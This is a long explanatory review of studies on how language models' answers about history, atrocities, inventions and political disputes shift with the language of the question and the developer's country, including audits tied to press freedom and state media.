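A larger comparison used an LLM judge, a language model that rates other models' answers, to score responses to 828 questions about six countries. The researchers checked its ratings against human ratings and found that correcting for its errors made little difference.

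| Model | Questions about China on which the Chinese answer was more favourable |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

Each company's stronger model had the wider gap, so poor Chinese ability alone does not explain it. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese. Chinese state media often defends those governments, which fits the explanation that the slant comes from the training text.

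These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. Both answers might criticize Mao, and the English one might be less accurate. The gap could also come partly from Chinese writing that no official influenced, as the experiment with ordinary web pages suggests.

The developer matters as well as the language. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4o and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions about China. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese regulation, so R1's slant may come from post-training as well as from the training text.

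To test whether ordinary users would see the same gap, the researchers took 822 messages mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations that people shared in return for free use of ChatGPT. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese.

In a sample of 98 ChatGPT conversations about Chinese politics from the WildChat dataset, 46 opened with a request to write something and 29 with a question. Many of the requests were for school essays or work documents. If a model slants this writing the way it slants its answers, the slant can reach readers who never used the chatbot.

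### The 37-country audit

In the last study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside China. They chose 37 countries that each have their own national language and are home to at least 70% of its speakers. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in the national language and in English, with about 134 questions per country. They then compared the gap between the answers in the two languages with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which the campaign group Reporters Without Borders compiles.

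The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour those in power. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical. Six countries were in the lowest category for press freedom: India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Türkiye and Vietnam.

English-language news is often hostile to unfree governments, which alone could produce the gap, so the researchers repeated part of the audit with Spanish and then Chinese in place of English. The pattern persisted for every model except Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. To test whether the models were simply more positive about everything in certain languages, the researchers also asked about the United States and China instead of the home country, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Questions about named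 leaders produced smaller differences than questions about countries and institutions, probably because the Claude models avoided judging politicians.

These checks make government control of the press a more likely explanation, but the study is still correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth and in how much text they put online. Some of their governments may be popular, and people would then write favourably about them without pressure. The questions were also mostly about present-day politics, and a government that controls the news may have less control over what people write about a medieval battle.

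### Do the results hold for newer models?

The paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and companies had essentially retired the models it covered by the time it was published. So the researchers repeated the memorization test, the Chinese–English comparison and the 37-country audit on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In a Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, they report that the original findings held. GPT-5.5's answers in the local language still favoured those in power more in countries where the press was less free.

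The researchers changed the method in several ways, so it is hard to tell whether the effect has grown. The original audits counted a model's refusal as an answer. According to *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, a refusal usually lost to a real answer in the other language. The new audits leave out any question that a model refused in either language. *Cross-National Audit* gives refusal rates from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek's model refuses the most sensitive questions, the audit compares its answers only on less sensitive ones. The judging also changed, from one model for each answer to a panel of six for most answers.

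The memorization test has a similar problem. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the official phrases, which agrees with earlier research on model size. But the researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment and allowed them 256 tokens instead of 64. For all models, they counted a match anywhere in the output. A longer output has more places for a match, so some of the increase may come from the new procedure.

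The replication is therefore good evidence that the pattern has lasted, but weaker evidence that it has become stronger. It didn't repeat the continued pretraining, so the causal evidence still comes from two fairly small models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

### When should an institution have the most influence?

Waight and colleagues argue that institutions other than governments can also influence a model in this way. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a critical mass of a particular kind of content, phrases its key ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in the training text and spoken mostly in the country concerned. These conditions are hypotheses, and the researchers tested only part of the last one outside politics.

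For that test, the researchers used childhood vaccination schedules. Health ministries publish these in standard wording and have little competition as official sources. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive each dose. Every model most often gave the American schedule. Even for doses that a country gives at a different age than the United States does, the models gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time.

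GPT-4o followed a country's own schedule more often when few people elsewhere spoke its language. It gave the local age for an estimated 8% of the doses on which the country differs from the United States when 60% of the language's speakers lived in the country, and for about 17% when 98% did. Even then, American recommendations still dominated. Where a historical subject is well covered in English, the English text may outweigh local accounts in the same way.

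### Would a group of encyclopedia editors meet these conditions?

The editors of a Wikipedia language edition produce much less text than the Chinese state. Pages from Wikipedia itself make up 0.04% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Wikipedia's wording appears in 0.13%, about three times as many, so it spreads to other sites much as official wording does. In Croatian, Wikipedia might supply anywhere from 1% to more than a fifth of the training text, depending on the developer's choices.

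However, the condition concerns a particular kind of content, so editors may reach a critical mass on obscure subjects without coming close to it on famous ones. Journalists and historians have written a great deal in Croatian about the Jasenovac camp, but the Wikipedia article on a minor battle or a single village, together with its copies, could be most of the Croatian text on that subject in a model's training data.

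The amount of text that clearly changed Llama 2 was also small, at most 3.3 million tokens of scripted news. The whole Croatian edition of Wikipedia probably contains many times that. However, Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news alone at the end of its pretraining, whereas a developer would normally mix Wikipedia with other text.

Editors can name things very consistently, as they did for occupied parts of Ukraine in Ruwiki, the altered copy of Russian Wikipedia. Titles, links and categories repeat these names across an edition. But an argument about who started a war may appear in only one article, whereas a government can have dozens of newspapers print it in the same words. If repetition matters as much as Waight and colleagues think, a model should pick up the editors' names for things more readily than their arguments.

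Editors differ most from a government in how much of the text in a language they control. The Chinese state floods the web with its own version of events and removes others. The administrators of the Croatian edition could delete text and block users only within Wikipedia, so a model's Croatian web training text would still have included some of their critics' writing.

Croatian also fits the language condition poorly. It has far less text than English or Russian, but it shares most of its vocabulary with Bosnian and Serbian, so a model can learn a rival account of the same events from very similar tokens. Hungarian fits better because it has no close relative among the large languages and most of its speakers live in Hungary. Greenlandic would fit even better, but its Wikipedia had almost no Greenlandic editors and very little text.

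These conditions suggest that editors should influence a model most on subjects that few other people have written about, in languages without close relatives. The Croatian takeover is the best documented, but it concerned some of the most widely discussed events in the country's history, so researchers who studied only that case could find little effect and wrongly conclude that editors have none anywhere. Nobody has yet run the continued pretraining experiment with a captured edition's articles in place of scripted news.

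## Do models tell different histories in different languages?

Chatbots asked about the invention of radio mention the Russian physicist Alexander Popov in 85% of their answers in Russian and 48% of their answers in other languages. They mention the Italian Guglielmo Marconi nearly every time, whatever the language. Other audits have found that the language of a question can change the death toll a model gives, or whether it names the right perpetrators of a genocide. But in two studies of political history, translating the questions made little difference.

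A model's answers in different languages may differ in the people they mention, the facts they give, or the emphasis they put on the same facts. If two answers contradict each other on a fact, at least one is wrong. But both may be accurate when only one mentions Popov, even though their readers will come away with different ideas of who mattered.

### Who gets credit for an invention?

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (*Same question, different history*, June 2026) asked 11 models from American, Chinese and European companies about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages, nine of them European. For each dispute they wrote an open question, such as who invented the radio, and others that asked which of two named rivals did it. They put every question to every model five times and analysed 75,896 answers.

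A language model then listed the claimants each answer mentioned. A second language model from another company did the same for answers from nine of the 11 models, and the two agreed on 98.4% of decisions. No person checked a sample of the labels. The researchers gave each claimant the language of the country that mainly champions the claim, so Nikola Tesla counts as English and Antonio Meucci, who worked in the United States, as Italian.

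| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Claimant's language | Mentioned in that language | Mentioned in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
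| Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86% | 87% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |

The models mention the famous English-speaking inventors almost every time, whatever language the question is in. Someone who asks in Portuguese will usually hear about both the Wright brothers and Alberto Santos-Dumont, while someone who asks only in English may hear about just the Wright brothers.

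Guey and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio. If a model mentions someone with probability p, the odds are p / (1 − p). Asking in a claimant's own language multiplied those odds by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43), after controlling for answer length, question form, and how prominent and how officially honoured the claimant was. A ratio of 1.80 would raise a 50% chance to 64%, but a 95% chance only to 97%. The average gain was 6.3 percentage points, so Popov's 37 points are an extreme case.

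Some of the smaller gains may mean little. The researchers included magnetic resonance imaging as a control because all three of its claimants count as English, so no other language has a candidate of its own. English answers still mentioned each claimant two to four points more often than answers in other languages did, and Meucci's gain of six points in Italian is not much larger.

Not every national hero has an advantage in his own language. Nicolae Paulescu, whom many Romanians credit with discovering insulin, did no better in Romanian than in other languages. But two of the three insulin questions already contained his name, which left little room for him to gain, and the Romanian figure comes from only 165 answers.

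The form of the question also affects how often models leave out a dispute altogether. Only 4.6% of all answers presented one person as the undisputed inventor, but about four in five of the questions named two rivals, which makes it hard to ignore one of them. When the question named nobody, the share was 11.2%. The language effect was also stronger for these open questions, with an odds ratio of 3.01. Most people who ask who invented the radio presumably don't name the candidates, so the open questions are probably the better guide to what users see.

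### Does Wikipedia explain the Popov effect?

The Soviet state did much to make Popov famous in Russia, campaigning for him as the inventor of radio and giving the invention an annual holiday. Guey and colleagues checked each claimant for eight kinds of official honour, including holidays, stamps, statues and places in school textbooks, and Popov had all eight. Claimants with more honours tended to gain more from their own language, but Choe Yun-ui and the Swiss clockmaker Jost Bürgi, a claimant to the invention of logarithms, had none and still gained.

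The researchers also measured the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in every language. Length had no clear effect of its own, and controlling for it only reduced the odds ratio for language from 1.59 to 1.50. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of how editors influence a model, which is that a longer biography makes a person more prominent in its answers.

It doesn't rule out subtler ones. A short article can make a strong claim, and the answer to this question may depend on how the Russian article about radio treats Popov, not on the length of his biography. The measure also leaves out copies of Wikipedia's wording on other sites. Still, Russians also learn about Popov from textbooks, newspapers and museum websites, so this is a poor case for isolating the influence of a narrow community. A better test would use a claim that only a few editors promote.

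### Romanian history in four languages

Disputes over inventions are fairly harmless, but *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) covers subjects that Romania and its neighbours have quarrelled over for generations. The researchers gave 13 models 14 statements, which a medieval historian had helped phrase, in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. One statement describes the Treaty of Trianon, under which Hungary lost Transylvania to Romania, as an injustice to Hungarians. Another holds Ion Antonescu's wartime regime responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania.

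Each model answered yes or no, rated its agreement from 1 to 10, and then wrote an essay of up to 500 words. Another language model rated the essay's position on the same scale.

Answers in the four languages agreed almost perfectly about Antonescu's responsibility and Ottoman rule over the Romanian lands, but diverged on subjects closer to national pride. The researchers scored how closely the answers in each language matched the most common answer across all models and languages, with 1 as full agreement. Hungarian answers scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Russian answers scored 0.31 on whether the Roman province of Dacia kept its population, language and culture after the Romans left, a claim central to the Romanian account of the nation's origins. Russian answers scored 0.15 on a statement praising the communist ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions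 to public welfare.

The statement about Transylvania comes closest to a question of fact. Hungary's own census of 1910 recorded a Romanian-speaking majority there, though not an overwhelming one, so a model that answered no might have been wrong or might have objected to the word "predominantly". The statement about Ceaușescu calls his contributions "irrefutable", which is a judgement, and a translator could easily make that word stronger or weaker. A model that responds differently to such statements in different languages hasn't necessarily learned different facts in each.

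The format also mattered. Models often answered yes to a statement and then gave it a low score, or the reverse. Forcing a yes or no answer can also make a small difference between languages look like a reversal. Suppose a model has a 55% probability of answering yes in Romanian and a 45% probability in Hungarian. Its most likely answer changes from yes to no, although the probabilities differ by only 10 percentage points.

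The same model could also contradict itself under identical settings. Cocu and colleagues repeated the test four times and counted how often a model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time.

| Language | Questions with the same yes or no in all four runs | Typical variation in the 1–10 score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 75% | 0.59 |
| Hungarian | 75% | 0.87 |
| Romanian | 78% | 0.74 |
| Russian | 81% | 0.70 |

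Models changed their answers in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases even when the language stayed the same. Auditors who ask each question only once per language can mistake this inconsistency for a difference between languages. If a model answers yes 70% of the time in both Romanian and Hungarian, asking once in each language will produce different answers 42% of the time. Repeating the questions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, especially with only 14 statements.

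Cocu and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the training text in each language, but they didn't examine any of it. Their explanation fits the low Hungarian score on Transylvania. It is less obvious why Russian text in particular would lead models to disagree about Dacia in the third century.

### When the facts change

The clearest early evidence that a model gives different facts in different languages comes from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflicts. They gave the model the date and place of each strike and asked how many people had died, 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

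The death tolls were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic (±11 percentage points) and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish (±12). Some answers gave no death toll because the model denied that the strike had happened or described a different event. This was much more common in Hebrew and Turkish. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, the model repeatedly mentioned 13 Turkish captives whom the Kurdish militant group PKK had killed in a cave in 2021.

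GPT-3.5 does not seem to have repeated the Arabic press in its Arabic answers and the Israeli press in its Hebrew ones. The researchers searched Arabic news reports from the days after the strikes and found death tolls that matched the international database. GPT-3.5 gave higher figures in both languages, and its Arabic figures were further from the truth than its Hebrew ones, even though the Arabic press had supplied some of its training text. The model had probably attached the death tolls of better-known attacks, or running totals for a whole war, to strikes it had little information about.

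For Turkish, gaps in news coverage may be the better explanation. The researchers found a Turkish report with a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. A model trained on such coverage would have little information to use when asked in Turkish, which fits its tendency to change the subject.

A smaller test of GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, showed differences in the same direction. But Steinert and Kazenwadel chose conflicts in which language divides the two sides unusually clearly, and they describe these as cases most likely to show an effect. The results can't show how large the gap would be in a current model.

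### Errors about mass atrocities

A model may also get more facts wrong in one language because it handles that language badly. In *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the Holocaust, the Holodomor (the Soviet famine in Ukraine), the Cambodian genocide and the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda. They wrote nine yes-or-no questions about each event, many based on claims that deniers make. They asked the questions in English and in one other language per event: German, Ukrainian, Khmer and French, respectively.

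Of 370 answers, 37 were wrong, and 18 of those were in Khmer. The models got about a third of the Khmer questions wrong, but only 2 of 45 when the researchers asked about Cambodia in English. Ukrainian answers about the Holodomor were as accurate as English ones, with one error in each language, even though Ukrainian also has a fairly small share of the web. Its share is still nearly four times as large as Khmer's.

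Some of the Khmer answers resembled nationalist accounts. Meta's Llama blamed the Vietnamese for the genocide and used a derogatory Khmer word for them. Other answers portrayed the Khmer Rouge, who committed the genocide, as patriots resisting Vietnam. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, often failed to produce a usable answer and once replied with only the name of the temple complex Angkor Wat.

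Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions built on a denier's claim are weak evidence that a model has inherited its sources' framing, because a model that doesn't understand the question will agree with the denier about half the time by chance. The written justifications are more informative, since a model is unlikely to produce a detailed story about Vietnamese guilt by guessing. They suggest that both a poor command of Khmer and slanted sources were involved, but the study can't show how much each contributed.

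When Ulloa and colleagues repeated the questions four months later, 96% of the answers were the same. These answers were much more consistent than the ones about Romanian history, perhaps because most of Ulloa's questions have a clear answer. Six of the eight answers that changed from wrong to right came from Mixtral in Khmer.

Differences between products can also outweigh those between languages. In September 2023, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova asked three chatbots 74 questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine (*High-Risk Memories?*, 2026). Even the best combinations of chatbot and language were accurate only about half the time. Google's Bard was almost twice as likely to be inaccurate in Russian as in the other two languages, while Microsoft's Bing Chat did worst in Ukrainian and ChatGPT varied less.

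Distorted Russian text does not fully explain the results, because the three products did not all do worst in Russian. On some questions about massacres of Poles, Bing Chat and ChatGPT did unusually well in Russian. Makhortykh and colleagues suggest that Russian sources may describe those massacres more accurately. Their result shows why it is unsafe to call one language's training text reliable or unreliable as a whole. But they asked each question only once, and all three products have changed greatly since.

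### When only the emphasis changes

Steinert and Kazenwadel also asked GPT-3.5 more generally what had happened in each airstrike and compared the vocabulary of its answers. The Arabic answers mentioned civilian deaths more than twice as often as the Hebrew ones, and mentioned the killing of children six times as often. The word "terrorist" appeared more than six times as often in the Hebrew answers. Every sentence in both accounts could still be true, because a strike can kill both a militant and a child.

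An answer can also look like denial when it only disputes a word or a date in the question. In the study of atrocities, Llama and Mixtral accepted "genocide" as an accurate word for the killing of Europe's Jews when asked in English, but rejected it in German. Ulloa and colleagues counted the German answers as wrong, but they explain that German writers often avoid the word because they consider it too weak for the Holocaust, and that Llama objected to the question's dates, 1930 to 1950.

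Omission is harder to attribute to a language, because models leave out unpleasant facts even when the language stays the same. For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote a factual account and a version that a government or political movement had promoted. They then asked five mid-sized models for eleven kinds of text, including textbook passages, museum labels and social media posts, and had three other models judge which account each text resembled.

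Under neutral instructions, between 10.6% and 31.6% of texts, depending on the model, did not match the factual account. Even in these texts, the models rarely endorsed the false version outright. More often they softened or left out the worst facts, or treated both versions as equally valid. Social media posts and museum labels did worse than textbook passages and fact checks, perhaps because short or ceremonial texts leave less room for unwelcome detail.

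When the researchers explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the share of non-factual texts rose to between 80.7% and 96.9%. No historian helped write the reference accounts, although the judges' majority verdict agreed with that of five human raters on 86% of a sample of 30 texts. The benchmark doesn't compare languages, but its results are a reason to check whether the English answer leaves out the same thing before treating an omission in, say, a Croatian answer as evidence of a Croatian slant.

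The Bosnian news outlet Detektor found a similar weakness in an informal test in July 2025, when one of its journalists and a group of students from Tuzla asked chatbots about Srebrenica. One student remembered ChatGPT refusing to discuss the subject a year earlier. This time it replied that more than 8,000 men and boys had been killed and that international courts had recognized the crime as genocide. Yet when Detektor asked for a school essay on the heroic role of Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb general convicted of that genocide, the chatbot wrote one, even though it said he was not a hero when asked directly.

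A handful of conversations can't establish how often this happens, and Detektor didn't compare languages. But the improvement over a year shows that companies can change what a model says about a massacre without any change in what people have written about it. The essay on Mladić also shows how much a user's request can matter, since a student who asks for a heroic account may get one in any language.

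### Where translation made little difference

The strongest evidence against a large effect of language comes from *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026). The study uses the framework of economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who describe a country's political history as a changing balance between the power of the state and the power of society. Songhori had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, score both from 0 to 10 for each decade of a country's history.

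Songhori then repeated the scoring for France, China, Iran, Chile and Lebanon, with the instructions translated into each country's main language. The average scores typically moved by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. The scores also rose and fell at nearly the same times in both versions, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. Scores differed more between models than between languages.

This doesn't show that the models had learned the same history in each language. Songhori points out that they often listed the events and reasoned in English even when the instructions were in Persian or Chinese. The comparison also averaged four models, so a rise in one model's score would partly cancel out a fall in another's. And it compared only the scores, so it could miss differences in the events behind them. For example, two accounts of Iran in the 1980s could mention different victims and still both describe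 the state as powerful.

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, also report that language made only a marginal difference. They collected 109 events from conflicts among the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. For each event, they gave four models a neutral description and two opposing national viewpoints, and asked which viewpoint was correct. The models could also answer that both were equally correct or both were wrong. They repeated the test in Russian, French and Chinese.

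The change was more than "marginal" for some individual models. On the 14 events involving the United States and China, GPT-4o mini chose the American viewpoint 79% of the time in English and 57% in Chinese. The Chinese model Qwen2.5 did the opposite, choosing the American viewpoint 29% of the time in English and 50% in Chinese. Each of these differences amounts to three events, so chance could account for much of them. On average, the four models chose the American viewpoint 52% of the time in English and 50% in Chinese, and the Chinese viewpoint 20% of the time in English and 29% in Chinese.

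Telling the models to answer as a Chinese patriot had a far larger effect. In English, this instruction led every model to choose the Chinese viewpoint for at least 93% of the same events. The models could identify the Chinese position, but asking in Chinese wasn't enough to make them choose it.

### Which questions bring out a difference?

Part of the explanation is probably that some questions already contain more of the answer than others. Salnikov and colleagues supplied both viewpoints, so the models only had to choose between them. With an open question, the model has to supply the people and events itself, and text in the language of the question can have the most influence on which ones it mentions. The inventions audit supports this directly, since the language effect was stronger when the question named nobody. Waight and colleagues also found a wide gap between Chinese and English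 when they let models write freely about China.

A model's answers to narrow questions may differ between languages even when its broad judgements agree. A score for the power of the French state over a decade depends on dozens of events, most of them well known in many languages, and leaving out a few would hardly change it. But a question about how many people were killed in one airstrike depends on a single fact, which may appear only a few times in the model's training data or not at all.

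Reasoning in English could also narrow the gap. A model that works through a Persian question in English may draw on the same facts as it would for an English question, while one that answers directly in Persian may depend more on Persian text. Guey and colleagues switched off the internal reasoning of two models because the models kept using up their allotted length before answering. Nobody has tested whether Popov would appear as often in other languages, or less often in Russian, if the models reasoned first.

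These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the studies differ in their models, languages and subjects as well as their questions. To separate the causes, researchers would have to ask the same models about the same events in several formats. The Romanian study did this, but it used too few statements to show which formats widen the gap between languages.

It is also unclear whether the difference comes from the language of the question or the language of the answer. In the inventions audit, the models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so the two changed together. Guey and colleagues propose asking in different languages while requiring every answer in the same one. If models answering in English still mentioned Popov more often when asked in Russian than when asked in English, the language of the question would be enough to produce the Russian account.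 If they didn't, the effect would come from writing in Russian, and a user might avoid it by asking for the answer in another language.

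## Do models take different sides in political disputes when the language changes?

In 2023, GPT-4 answered that Crimea belonged to Russia when researchers asked in Russian, and to Ukraine when they asked in Ukrainian. Newer models' answers also shift towards the side whose language the user writes in, but often not enough to change which side they favour. The developer also affects the answers. In an audit of answers about disputes between the United States and China, the difference between Chinese and American models was about as large as the difference between Mandarin and English.

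### Who owns a disputed territory?

The Crimea answers come from BorderLines, a dataset introduced in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023). It has 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 territories, taken from an English Wikipedia list of territorial disputes. Each question asks which country a territory belongs to, in English or in the main language of one of the claimants.

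Morocco claims Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. In the researchers' example, a model assigns Ceuta to Spain when asked in Spanish or English and to Morocco when asked in Arabic. The scoring gives 100 for each match and 0 for each mismatch:

- The English answer names the country in control, so factual recall is 100.
- The answer in the controlling country's language, Spanish, also names Spain, which scores 100.
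- The answer in the other claimant's language, Arabic, names Morocco, which scores 0.
- Only one of the three pairs of answers agrees (Spanish and English), so consistency is 33.

If C is the average score in the controlling countries' languages and N is the average in the other claimants' languages, the bias score is

100 × (C − N) / N.

For Ceuta alone, N is zero and the formula gives no result, so it works only on averages over many territories. Li and colleagues applied the formula to GPT-4 with different instructions. In one version, they told the model to begin its answer "As a UN peacekeeper", and in another, "As a citizen of" the country whose language they were using.

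| Instruction | C | N | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one country | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2 |
| Answer as a citizen | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8 |

Depending on the wording, a few words at the start of the prompt halved the bias score or raised it by more than half. When told to answer as a peacekeeper, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Ukraine in both languages. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2025) reports that giving models documents in several languages also makes their answers to such questions more consistent.

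Part of the difference may come from ambiguity in the question. "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could be about who controls Crimea or who has the legal right to it, and Russian and Ukrainian media differ in which they stress. GPT-4's Russian answer mentioned that other countries recognize Crimea as Ukrainian, and its Ukrainian answer called the annexation illegal. The model had the relevant facts in both languages but gave them different weight.

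The facts GPT-4 gave to support its answer could also change with the language of the question. When Li and colleagues asked it to reason from a territory's religion and language, it assigned the Golan Heights to Israel when prompted in Hebrew, citing Judaism and the Hebrew language, and to Syria when prompted in Arabic, citing Islam and the Arabic language. The territory's population is about half Israeli and half Arab, and most of the Arabs are Druze, not Muslim.

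BorderLines also compares the same model before and after post-training, which few studies do. The open model BLOOM named the controlling country 71.6% of the time in that country's language and 36.9% in the other languages. This gap fell from about 35 points to 18 in BLOOMZ, a version further trained to follow instructions. But accuracy in English also fell, from 58.4% to 50.3%, which isn't far above guessing when most questions have two options. A model that guesses shows no language gap, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the model lost knowledge.

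### Do newer models still change their answers?

Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5, about 24 political issues. The researchers tried reversing the question, adding arguments for one or both sides, and translating the question into the languages of the countries involved. Translation changed the models' positions more than any other method, usually in favour of the side whose language the question was in. It did not change their positions on whether Palestinians are oppressed or whether four Arab states were right to blockade Qatar.

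The translations weren't always equivalent, however. In the paper's example about the war in Ukraine, the Ukrainian question asks which side is justified, but the Russian one asks roughly which side came forward in the conflict. A model might answer "Russia" to the second question without supporting Russia. The researchers also asked only three versions of each question and used a setting that makes answers vary.

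*Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) is a larger study of the war that covers newer models. GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with twenty statements in 112 languages, ten times each. Half the statements favoured Russia's case and half Ukraine's. The balance is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian).

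| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin | −42.7 |
| Sango | −27.3 |

At least on these statements, the models favoured Ukraine on average in every language, but less strongly in Russian and slightly less still in Mandarin. This fits Waight and colleagues' finding that several models defend Russia more in Chinese, as Chinese state media does.

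Chupilkin also matched the languages to countries. Among 41 donors, those that had given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies tended to have more pro-Ukrainian answers in their languages (a correlation of −0.71). Sango was at the less pro-Ukrainian end of the scale. It is spoken in the Central African Republic, where Russian military personnel have supported the army. But a model that barely understands Sango would probably agree about equally with both sides, which would also move its balance towards zero, and this measure can't distinguish that confusion from sympathy for Russia. The problem is much less likely in Russian, Swedish or Mandarin, which have plenty of training text.

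### Is it Mandarin, or any language except English?

*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audits models on disputes between the United States and China in English, Mandarin and Portuguese. It includes Portuguese because a model might give weaker or stranger answers in every language except English, which would look like a Chinese slant in an audit of only English and Mandarin. The study, since updated with newer models, covers five Chinese models, five American ones and one French one, with questions on seven subjects, including Taiwan, Xinjiang and trade.

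Some models agree with almost anything, so the researchers also gave each model both a statement and its reverse. For example, one statement was that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and its reverse was that the commitment would do more to undermine stability. They scored every answer from −2 (most favourable to China) to +2 (most favourable to the United States) and averaged the scores for the two versions. A model that agrees with both gets +1 and −1, which average to zero. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second gets +1 both times, which suggests a real position.

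This changed the conclusion about some models. Mistral agreed with statements more readily than any other model, but its answers averaged a practically neutral +0.05. The Chinese model Qwen averaged −0.73.

All 11 models moved towards China's side in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points, with shifts ranging from 0.49 to 1.32. In Portuguese the average shift was only 0.12, and three models didn't move towards China at all. Switching out of English therefore doesn't by itself explain most of the Mandarin effect.

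Portuguese shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English, though, so a model may be able to use more of its English knowledge in Portuguese than in Mandarin. A harder test would use a language that is as different from English as Mandarin is, but whose speakers have little stake in the dispute.

### How much depends on the developer?

Averaged over both languages, the five Chinese models scored −0.75 and the five American ones +0.12. That 0.87-point difference is almost the same size as the Mandarin effect. Mandarin seems to shift both groups by nearly the same amount. If both shift by the average of 0.84 points, their scores would be roughly as follows.

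| Developer's country | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +0.54 | −0.30 |
| China | −0.33 | −1.16 |

By this estimate, an American model answering in Mandarin takes about the same position as a Chinese model answering in English. The user's language and the developer's country can each produce a similar answer, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell which was responsible.

The developer's country mattered most on questions of sovereignty. The gap between the American and Chinese groups of models was 1.50 points on Taiwan and 1.18 on Xinjiang, but only 0.14 on the dominance of the dollar, where both groups' answers leaned towards China's position. Alali and colleagues found a similar divide in English. DeepSeek's answers supported China's government on all five questions about its policies, including Tibet and the South China Sea, while most other models' answers opposed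 it.

But comparing models by their developer's country doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because companies also choose the training text, whose effect researchers want to measure. A Chinese company, for example, may use more Chinese text or filter it differently. Guey and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI and only one from each other company, so they couldn't separate the effect of nationality from that of each company's other choices.

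### Do models reflect their creators' ideology?

The best-known argument for the developer's influence is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in up to six languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They began with a neutral prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what whoever wrote it probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".

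This method is closer to ordinary use than asking a model to choose a side, and it doesn't require researchers to decide in advance which disputes matter. The researchers labelled each figure's views and compared average ratings across the labels.

Both the language and the model's developer affected how favourably models described political figures. Models described supporters of China's government more favourably in Chinese, and figures who favoured Russia or the Soviet Union more favourably in Russian. Models from Western companies rated advocates of human rights and minority groups relatively highly, whatever the language. The sharpest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

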